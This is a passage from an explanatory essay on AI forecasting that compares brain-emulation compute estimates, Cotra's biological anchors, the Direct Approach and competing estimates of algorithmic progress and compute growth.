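Emulation aims to reproduce the brain's mechanism as well as its abilities. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, describes it in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* as copying the architecture that produces the behaviour. AGI does not require emulation, but emulation would be one way to reach it without first discovering how intelligence works.

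Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the hardware needed to emulate brains at two levels of detail. The simpler version treats each neuron as a point that adds up incoming signals and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments, applies the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and lets synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use. Under these assumptions, one modern graphics chip could run the brain of a worm or a fruit fly, and a small group of chips could run a mouse brain. A human brain would need a cluster on the scale of xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Neither version includes the lasting changes in synapses that form memories, so the emulated person could not learn anything new.

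The nearest attempt so far to simulate a whole human brain took place at Fudan University in China in 2024. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, researchers there simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of natural speed. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth as many as in a real brain, and guessed the wiring from a coarse scan of one researcher's head. The simulation tested whether computers could handle a network the size of a brain, and it did not reproduce anyone's mind.

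Schons thinks that simulating a human brain with even the simplest model neurons would take about 20,000 graphics chips. At roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, that is 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, far above the mechanistic range. One likely reason is that most simulations update every synapse at fixed intervals, typically 10,000 times a second, whereas Carlsmith counts at most one spike per synapse per second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when spikes arrive could cut the computation by a few orders of magnitude, although much of the software for this does not yet exist.

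The main obstacle to emulation is a lack of experimental data, not computing speed, according to the project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. A single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, according to Schons, yet nobody has built a digital worm that behaves like a real one in all the ways it should. The best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons, and only in immobilised worms. Fast enough hardware did not lead to working software in this case. The example counts less against the hardware view of AGI, because developers can train an AI on text and video without recording neurons.

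### A brain and a chip

Zanichelli and colleagues put the combined theoretical speed of the 100,000 H100s in Colossus at over 10²⁰ FLOP/s, using 16-bit numbers. That is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, the same as Carlsmith's figure for a brain. Nvidia has since released faster chips, but the H100 is a convenient unit for comparing the estimates.

| Estimate for one human brain | FLOP/s | H100 chips at full speed |
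|---|---|---|
| Enough, more likely than not (Carlsmith) | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.01 to 100 |
| Retina networks, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 10 to 100,000 |
| Emulation with spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
| A deep network for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 million |
| Emulation with the chemistry inside cells | 10²⁵ | 10 billion |

Unless one of the last two rows is right, developers already have enough arithmetic speed to run at least one system as capable as a brain, if they had the software. A high but not extreme figure could still limit how many copies they could run. Training would take additional computation, and Open Philanthropy hoped the brain estimates would help it work out how much.

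Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. El Capitan, a supercomputer that performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, or about 3 terabytes for every 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Storing one byte for each synapse in a human brain takes 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A machine with El Capitan's ratio of memory to speed would have to be about 30 to 300 times larger to store the synapses than to reach Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. When Izhikevich simulated a brain, storing the strengths of its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much memory, so his program had to work out the brain's anatomy again at every time step.

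Moving data is also a difficulty. A synapse stores information and processes signals in the same place, whereas a chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can use them, and a large system must also pass them between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak computing speed has grown 3 times, the speed of reading from memory 1.6 times, and the speed of communication between chips 1.4 times. Over ten years, these trends make arithmetic about 240 times faster, but memory access only 10 times faster and communication between chips only 5 times faster, so processors spend a growing share of their time waiting for data.

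A program that matches the brain's abilities without copying its synapses might need much less memory. The 100-billion-parameter language model in the earlier example takes up only 100 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. But producing each token requires reading every parameter, so at 50 tokens a second the chips must read 5 terabytes a second, while the arithmetic takes only 10¹³ FLOP/s, a hundredth of what one H100 can do. Companies reduce the reading needed per token by handling many conversations at once and using each parameter for all of them after fetching it. A robot that runs such a model on its own computer serves only itself, so it cannot share each read across many conversations.

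## How much computation training would take

Computers are probably already fast enough to run a system as capable as a person, but training one takes far more computation. People who think computing power determines when artificial general intelligence will arrive therefore now mostly ask how many operations the training would need.

Cotra (2020) made the best-known estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written for Open Philanthropy. Her target is transformative AI (TAI), in the form of a single model that, once many copies were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model need not be AGI, since an automated scientist that greatly sped up research could qualify without matching people at every cognitive task. She estimates how much computation training such a model would take with the algorithms of 2020, and treats later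 improvements in algorithms separately.

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to her report, explains why she estimates computation rather than another ingredient. Researchers had proposed many of today's successful methods decades earlier, but the methods became competitive only once there was enough computing power to run them at scale. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown 10 billion times since 2010, while better algorithms had made training only 44 times more efficient since 2012. Computation is also easy to measure, though this is a reason of convenience. The figure of 44 comes from programs that classify images. It measures the reduction in computation needed for something programs could already do, so it misses the value of algorithms that make something possible for the first time.

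### From a brain's speed to a training run

For most of her estimates, Cotra multiplies three quantities:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model needs to take in as much as a person takes in during one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model that reads 3,000 words in one second of clock time gets through about a thousand subjective seconds. Researchers can use this unit to compare a model with a brain even when the model runs much faster.

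She sets the first quantity at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for human designs being less efficient than natural ones.

The number of examples depends on how many parameters the model has. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs, and she thinks it would need to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second to keep up with human speech, reading and reactions. That makes 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She centres her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, a little below the number of synapses in a brain. Larger models need more examples, and she extrapolates from existing ones with the rule 1,700 × parameters^0.8:

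1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or about two per parameter.

The remaining quantity is the time horizon, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts text finds out after every token. A model that runs a company might have to wait years. If the horizon is one year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, the total is

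10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP.

Cotra gives a median of 10³⁸ for horizons of this order. Her medians do not always match a product of central values this closely, because she used a range of values for each quantity. For a horizon of 32 seconds, the same multiplication gives 2 × 10³², but her median is 10³¹.

### Seconds or years

The horizon is her largest source of uncertainty. She considers anything from one second to several years plausible, and her estimate of the computation needed for training varies by a factor of more than ten million across that range.

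Her argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly AI systems learn. Professional players of the video game StarCraft train for a few years, but DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 years' worth of play to reach a high standard. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and in 2020 it was much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. She thinks that to transform the economy, a model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. Researchers had used the standard training method for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so she doubted they would soon write a learning rule as good as the brain's.

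She expected them to get there by meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model with its own, better way of learning. Evolution did something similar by selecting animals that learned well. But an animal's success at learning shows up over a lifetime, so she inferred that training a model to learn well might also require examples that each last months or years.

There are several ways around this. A model can imitate experts, whose actions already take distant consequences into account. People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents praise a child for doing homework. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and have it chain them together, much as language models now write out intermediate steps before answering. Skills may also carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI's Dota program, which had a horizon of about two minutes,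 beat human players in a game that lasts about twenty because its quick fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

If a model needs both short and long practice, small changes in the mixture can greatly change its average horizon. Cotra imagines devoting a fixed share of the training examples to skills that take one second, the same share of what remains to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Training takes about 150,000 times as much computation in the second case.

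Progress since 2020 favours shorter horizons. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, and the best now complete software tasks that take an expert a few hours. But developers also train them on longer tasks with a reward at the end, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the improvement comes from that. A few hours is also much less than the months a person takes to learn a profession.

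### Six anchors

Cotra splits the horizons into three ranges, adds three other biological anchors, and weights each of the six by her probability that it best describes the minimum computation needed.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much as a brain does while growing up, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10²⁸ | 5% |
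| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, 1 to 1,000 seconds per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, 1,000 to 1 million seconds per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, 1 million to 1 billion seconds per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
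| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

Some later summaries give different figures. Epoch AI, for example, gives the short-horizon anchor a median of 10³² and a weight of 15%.

The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, far less than it would take to describe the connections in a brain. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design a network so compact. She finds the genome anchor more plausible as a guess at how much of a model's training must involve long horizons, if everything evolution learned over generations could fit in so little space. But she also has evidence against the anchor. On her main assumptions, a model that learned unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person would have cost about $200 million to train in 2020, which would explain why nobody had built one. If the size of the genome determined the cost, training would have cost under $3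 million, and someone should already have succeeded.

The evolution anchor requires a guess at how much computation all animals have performed. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For most of that time the typical animal was tiny, so she uses nematodes, a group of small worms. She assumes about 10²¹ animals alive at any moment, each performing about 10,000 FLOP/s:

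10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

All humans alive today together perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s by her figures, slightly less than the 10²⁵ she estimates for the worms. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating surroundings for the animals to sense and act in. Her total leaves this out, but she expects it to take much less computation than simulating the animals.

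Developers can probably produce intelligence with less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP, less than evolution performed in one second. If developers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Natural populations were also far larger than an efficient search would need, and which animals survived often depended on luck. For these reasons, Cotra gives a 90% chance that evolution's total or less would be enough. The estimate has little practical use, since in 2020 that total was nearly twenty orders of magnitude more than any developer could afford.

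### What a childhood adds up to

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with real training runs. A person takes about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to reach peak productivity. With Carlsmith's figure for the brain, this gives

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra raised this a thousandfold, to 10²⁷. Existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, and babies may be born with a head start from evolution, such as a readiness to recognise faces or to expect objects to have edges. She also considers training a kind of manufacturing, and cites Paul Christiano's comparison, which found that human technology tends to be 1,000 to 100,000 times as expensive to manufacture as its natural counterpart.

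She then took into account that transformative AI did not yet exist. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and companies would have spent far more if they had expected to get a transformative model. So she ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷, which moved the median to 10²⁸.

Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). Both estimates are uncertain because OpenAI and xAI haven't published their figures. If they are roughly right, training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as a human brain does in childhood and youth, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much.

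Unless one accepts a definition of AGI that such models already meet, this refutes the simplest version of the lifetime argument, in which current methods learn about as efficiently as a brain. A higher estimate of the brain's speed could save the argument only if it exceeded 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is above the whole range Carlsmith got by counting signals between neurons.

Grok 4 does not refute the anchor as Cotra states it. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every two to three years, as she assumed, each operation in 2025 was worth perhaps three to six in 2020. Grok 4's training was then equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, still short of 10²⁸. The higher anchors are hardly affected. The medium-horizon median, for example, is 60 million times Grok 4's total.

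The models may have lacked enough computation, a better way of learning, or a different kind of experience, and the comparison also does not show which. A growing child's brain uses much of its computation to process sight, sound and touch, and the child chooses what to look at and touch. Language models use most of theirs to process text that people wrote.

### An estimate without biology

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which bases its estimate of training computation on a scaling law instead of on the brain. It starts from the idea that a model can do the work of writing scientific papers if nobody can tell its papers from a scientist's. It then estimates how much training a model would need before a judge could no longer tell the difference.

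Scaling laws help to answer it because they predict how a model's error at guessing the next token falls with training. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one such law in 2022:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ tokens^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the error that no amount of training removes, because human writing is never fully predictable. The other two terms measure how far the model is from writing as people do, and how much evidence each token gives a judge, on average, about whether a person or the model wrote the text.

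Suppose these two terms have shrunk to 0.01. A judge who wants to be right with odds of ten to one needs evidence worth ln 10, or 2.3, which an ideal judge would collect after 2.3 ÷ 0.01 = 230 tokens. The median assumption in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* is that a trained human judge needs 53 times as much text, or about 12,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper. Under Hoffmann's law, reaching an error this small would take about 6 × 10³² FLOP with the best balance between parameters and tokens.

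The result depends enormously on how slow the judge is. Under Hoffmann's law, cutting the removable part of the error to a tenth takes about three million times as much computation. Epoch AI puts the 15th and 85th percentiles for the judge's slowness at about 10 and 290 times, a range that changes the required computation by more than nine orders of magnitude. It had no reliable data on the judge's slowness and based its estimate on an internal poll. The method therefore leaves nearly as much uncertainty as there is about brains.

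Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, because making a model capable may take less computation than training it to imitate human writing almost perfectly. Like Cotra, it also lowers the probability of amounts of computation that developers had already tried without producing transformative AI, about 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2023. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model, combined with assumptions about spending, chips and algorithms, gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median date of 2036. *A proposed method for forecasting AI* uses similar reasoning and arrives at 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with the algorithms of 2022 and a hard upper limit of about 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

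These figures overlap with Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors, which is some evidence that her answer does not depend on the comparison with brains. But both methods assume that trends fitted to much smaller models will continue for many more orders of magnitude. The Direct Approach also needs enough examples of the work. People have published millions of scientific papers, but few have written down everything they did in a year of running a laboratory. Because the Direct Approach measures success in text, it gives no estimate for AGI that must also do physical work.

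Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), includes running compute again. It links training compute to the share of tasks that AI can do, and running compute to the number of digital workers available to do them. It leaves out the supply of data, so a shortage of recordings of physical work, for instance, would not slow automation in the model.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher of the risks of advanced AI, thinks that estimates of training computation can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive. He argues this through imaginary conversations in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). In the first, set in 1988, Moravec forecasts strong AI for about 2010.

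He mainly argues that brains and computers use resources too differently to compare. Nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the 20 watts a brain uses, and he argues that computation is no better a guide. The amount of computation AGI needs depends on how AGI works, and people who understood that well enough to calculate the amount would be close to building it. He accepts that AGI will come eventually, since brains prove that general intelligence is possible. But he thinks people almost never get the timing of a new technology right until it is about two years away, and often not even then. He also thought Cotra's median date of about 2050 was too late.

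The comparison with electricity is a little unfair to Cotra. More computation has repeatedly made neural networks more capable, along curves that researchers could fit in advance, whereas giving a computer more watts does not make its programs more capable. This is a good reason to count computation, but it does not show that researchers can infer from the brain how much is enough.

Scott Alexander's blog post *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when ships will travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so he concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. Alexander also gives a reply on Cotra's behalf. In principle, a computer could play perfect Go by examining every possible game, although this would take far more computation than exists in the world. Every real Go program is a more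 efficient way of doing the same thing. Any new idea can count as a gain in efficiency, and Cotra's forecast already assumes that algorithms will become more efficient.

The reply works if new ideas are frequent and each reduces the required computation a little. Cotra assumes that efficiency doubles every two to three years, and many small discoveries could average out to that. A single discovery that cut the requirement a millionfold would not fit such a trend, and her model could not predict when it would happen. Alexander concedes this by having the Victorian use the same defence, arguing that a long enough ship stood on its end could already reach space, so all future progress is just a matter of making ships more efficient.

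In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Cold Takes, 2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful for setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive, rather than predicting an exact date. He argues that if some amount of computation would very probably be enough, and developers will be able to afford it by a certain year, then transformative AI will probably arrive by that year, because unknown shortcuts could bring the date forward but not delay it.

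How useful this limit is depends on which anchor sets it. Cotra gives an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, and says that someone could reasonably put the chance closer to a third. But that amount, 10³⁸ FLOP, is 200 billion times what Grok 4's training took. A limit that falls within a few decades depends on the lower anchors, which require a horizon of days at most or some other reduction in computation. Her date now looks late, mainly because effective compute grew faster than she assumed, but that leaves open whether the anchors are sound.

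### A missing learning method

Yudkowsky's objection is about what anyone can know in advance. Others, including LeCun, claim more specifically that developers are missing a learning method and will not get AGI from present methods at any affordable scale. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, came to a similar view by studying the brain.

In a 2021 essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes separates two processes that the evolution anchor combines, evolution's production of the brain's learning algorithm and each person's use of that algorithm over a lifetime. In AI, programmers write the learning algorithm, so he compares their work to evolution and a training run to a childhood. On this view, the anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP is irrelevant because nobody plans to find the algorithm by blind search. Once someone writes an algorithm about as good as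 the brain's, training might take close to the lifetime total, which developers passed years ago. Computing power would then no longer be a bottleneck, and the date of AGI would depend on when someone devises the algorithm.

The size of the genome gives him some support. Whatever evolution contributed to human learning must fit into the genome's 750 megabytes, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. That is less than a hundredth of the 100 gigabytes that the example 100-billion-parameter model takes up. A compact learning algorithm is therefore possible, but finding it could still be very hard, because natural selection tested each version over an organism's whole life and researchers don't yet understand how the genome builds a brain.

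Both sides cite the poor data efficiency of current systems. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the 3,000 years' worth of reading used to train GPT-3. Byrnes and LeCun take this as a sign that the learning method is wrong. Cotra thought it might also mean that models were still too small. By her estimate, the models of 2020 should have been less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, so it was too early to expect them to learn as people do.

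The argument from continual learning is harder to answer with more computation. A person who starts a new job makes mistakes, remembers them and is much better at it after six months. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so what it works out in one conversation does not change them. GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues reflects this. A longer training run would give the model more knowledge and skill to begin with, but would not by itself let it keep learning afterwards.

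Defenders of current methods point out that a model can learn within a conversation, from examples or corrections that stay in its input. This ability appeared in GPT-3 as a by-product of learning to predict text, and it is a simple form of the meta-learning that Cotra expected. In 2020 it worked only on tasks that a person could do from a description in under a minute, but models can now handle much longer ones. Software can also save a model's notes in files for it to read later, and developers can retrain it on records of its own work. Notes work better for facts and instructions than for skills, however, because a person can easily write down a colleague's preferences but not a feel for negotiating or for loosening a stiff bolt. Retraining could teach such skills, but it takes far more examples than a person needs.

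Sarma and colleagues call the choice between scaling up current methods and finding new ones arguably the central disagreement in forecasting AGI. Those who favour scaling say there is no principled reason to expect the trend of improvement to fail at any particular size, and that data generated by models can make up for a shortage of human data. But no law yet predicts how quickly a model will learn a new trade, since scaling laws predict how its average error falls.

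Researchers could measure this directly by training models of increasing size in the same way, giving each an unfamiliar skill to learn, and counting how many attempts it needs. If the number fell steadily towards the human level as models grew, more computation would be producing a better learning method, as Cotra expected. If the number levelled off well above the human level, Byrnes and LeCun would have the better case.

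Even then, computing power could affect when AGI arrives. The missing method may already be published and perform poorly only because nobody has tried it at a large enough scale, as was once the case with neural networks.

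## How fast usable computing power is growing

An estimate of how much computation AGI needs does not give a date on its own. A forecaster also has to know how much computation developers can use now and how quickly that amount grows:

years to wait = log₁₀(computation needed ÷ computation available now) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson also divided distance by speed to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to nearly all of them.

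Effective compute is the product of four factors: how much developers spend, how many operations each dollar buys, how long a training run lasts, and how efficient the algorithms are. The first three multiply to give physical compute. Suppose that in one year a company doubles its spending, each dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and the run lasts 1.25 times as long. Physical compute then grows by a factor of 3.5. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given result to a third, effective compute grows by a factor of 10.5.

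Some of these factors can grow for longer than others. Extending a run from a hundred days to a year multiplies the computation by 3.65, but a company can hardly repeat that increase, because a rival that starts later will have better chips and algorithms and may finish first.

### What the 2020 forecast got wrong

Effective compute grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year from 2020 to 2025, while Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6. Physical compute alone grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, coincidentally the same as the forecast for the total, and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year. These figures come from John Crox's report card, which compared Davidson's updated version of Cotra's model with Epoch AI's data. Scott Alexander used it in February 2026 to revisit Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

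If AGI is ten orders of magnitude away, the wait at each rate is

10 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 = 10 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 18 years

10 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 = 10 ÷ 1.029 ≈ 9.7 years.

Counting from 2020, the first rate gives a date of 2038 and the second gives late 2029. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model's predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation, though they ignored the lengthening of training runs. Their big mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the measured rate was threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between the forecast and measured growth in usable computing power.

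Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She based her estimate mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best of 2012. The computation needed halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress on training a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

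Her adjustment made the error worse but did not cause most of it. With 1.7 in place of 1.3, the ten orders of magnitude would still have taken about 15 years. Alexander blames the choice of task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the large savings. Savings come faster on tasks that the best systems can barely do, which are the ones that matter for AGI.

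If usable computing power grows 10.7-fold a year, a hundredfold error in the anchors moves the forecast date by less than two years. Alexander adds that Cotra's forecast would barely change if she kept only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

### Computation spent on answering

Alexander thinks the method itself has mostly held up. AI has improved since 2020 largely because developers used more computation, as Cotra assumed. He sees no sign yet of the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected to invalidate such calculations.

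Critics of this defence reply that the new paradigm did arrive, with reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can therefore get better answers by using more computation on each query. The critics say that training GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much computation as training GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before, yet progress sped up. Cotra's model tracks only training compute, so it leaves out gains from using more computation to answer queries.

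The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a 500-token answer takes 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about 10¹⁶ FLOP. A billion answers with that much reasoning would take 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the model.

Alexander accepts that METR's measurements of task length began to rise faster in 2024, but he considers the change too small to matter in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. The available measurement supports him. Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times more training compute, which is roughly one year's growth at the measured rate. But those benchmarks consist of short questions, and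 the gain may be larger on work that takes hours.

The critics are right that nobody could have predicted the gain from extra computation at answering time from past growth in training compute. Users also pay for this computation again with every answer, and on hard tasks it can cost more than the wage of a person who could do the work. It could therefore produce a system that matches professionals but costs too much to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI.

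### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

Epoch AI's figure of 3 matches the result of a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who looked at language models from 2012 to 2023. They counted only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Two estimates from late 2025 are much higher.

Ho and colleagues produced one of them for Epoch AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They combined many benchmarks into one capability score and assumed that

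capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, since those share their algorithms. Their central value was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of better algorithms was worth as much as multiplying the training compute by

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

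The result is very sensitive to k, which comes from 12 of Meta's Llama models in three families. Depending on the family used, the result ranges from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a range of scores on a benchmark index, he found the smallest amount of training compute that had reached the score by each date and measured how fast that amount fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and his weighted average was 57-fold. One reader suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute had inflated the result, but when Scher left them out, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed the same.

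| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute for the same result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times (1 to 50) | The most capable models, leaving out those known to be copied from larger ones |
| Scher | 20 times (2 to 200), his overall view | Catching up with existing models |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | 10 times (2 to 50), its author's best guess | All stages of training |

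Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher wanted to know how soon others can match a capability once someone has reached it. Followers have an advantage because they can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation helps much less when a company is trying to build something more capable than any existing model, so Scher's rate is more useful for estimating how quickly AGI would spread than when it will first appear.

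Reasoning models also complicate the comparison. Scher checked his result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that training efficiency improved about 40-fold a year. But the newer model costs more to run because it writes many more tokens for each answer. Part of the apparent gain in training efficiency therefore comes from shifting computation from training to answering.

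Small samples also distort estimates of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million. But the difference arose because the two companies had algorithms of different quality at the same time. Most methods assume the whole industry is equally advanced at any given date, and the newsletter's author concedes that this assumption could have badly distorted one of his papers.

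Agreement between estimates is not always strong evidence that they are right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of algorithmic progress that fall between about 3 and 4 times a year. One is the figure for pre-training, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, and one is based on the falling price of running open models, which need not follow the cost of training them.

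A more basic problem is that the gain from an algorithm may depend on how much computation it runs on. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks researchers used for text before 2017. A modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continues, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10²³. At 2023 levels of training compute, the switch to transformers accounted for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of data.

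Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms might have improved by a factor of only 20 in a decade at 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 1.35 a year, which is close to Cotra's assumption. Her rate may therefore have been about right for small models. That would also help explain why a study of AlexNet, a small model by today's standards, found slow progress. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

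If the pattern holds, forecasters can't treat physical compute and algorithms as separate factors and multiply them, because much of the measured progress in algorithms would come from running a few old ideas on more chips. That progress would slow down if training runs stopped growing. *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, leaves out this dependence, according to its documentation. The newsletter's author thinks better training data explains much of the remaining progress. Companies now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with other models and spend billions of dollars on it. Gains from better data may depend less on chips.

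The assumed rate of algorithmic progress also affects whether recent models are evidence against the biological anchors. If algorithms had improved 3 times a year since 2020, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that trained Grok 4 would equal 10²⁹ with the algorithms of 2020, already above the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸. At 10 times a year, they would equal 5 × 10³¹, also above the short-horizon median of 10³¹. Anyone who accepts the highest rates and does not consider Grok 4 transformative therefore has a reason to doubt both anchors. They should expect AGI to need more computation than the anchors suggest, which offsets some of the time saved by faster progress in algorithms.

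### Whether supply can keep up

Companies were still increasing their spending on computation late in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its spending is quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's is tripling.

The total supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives an increase by a factor of 2.6 in a year, as of November 2026. A single developer's computing power can grow faster than that only if the developer takes a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing power goes to other uses, so there is some room for this. Once developers can no longer increase their share, training compute can grow no faster than the chip supply unless training runs get longer. With algorithms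 still improving by a factor of 3 a year, effective compute would then grow by a factor of 7.8 a year, and ten orders of magnitude of growth would take about 11 years instead of 9.7.

#### Capital

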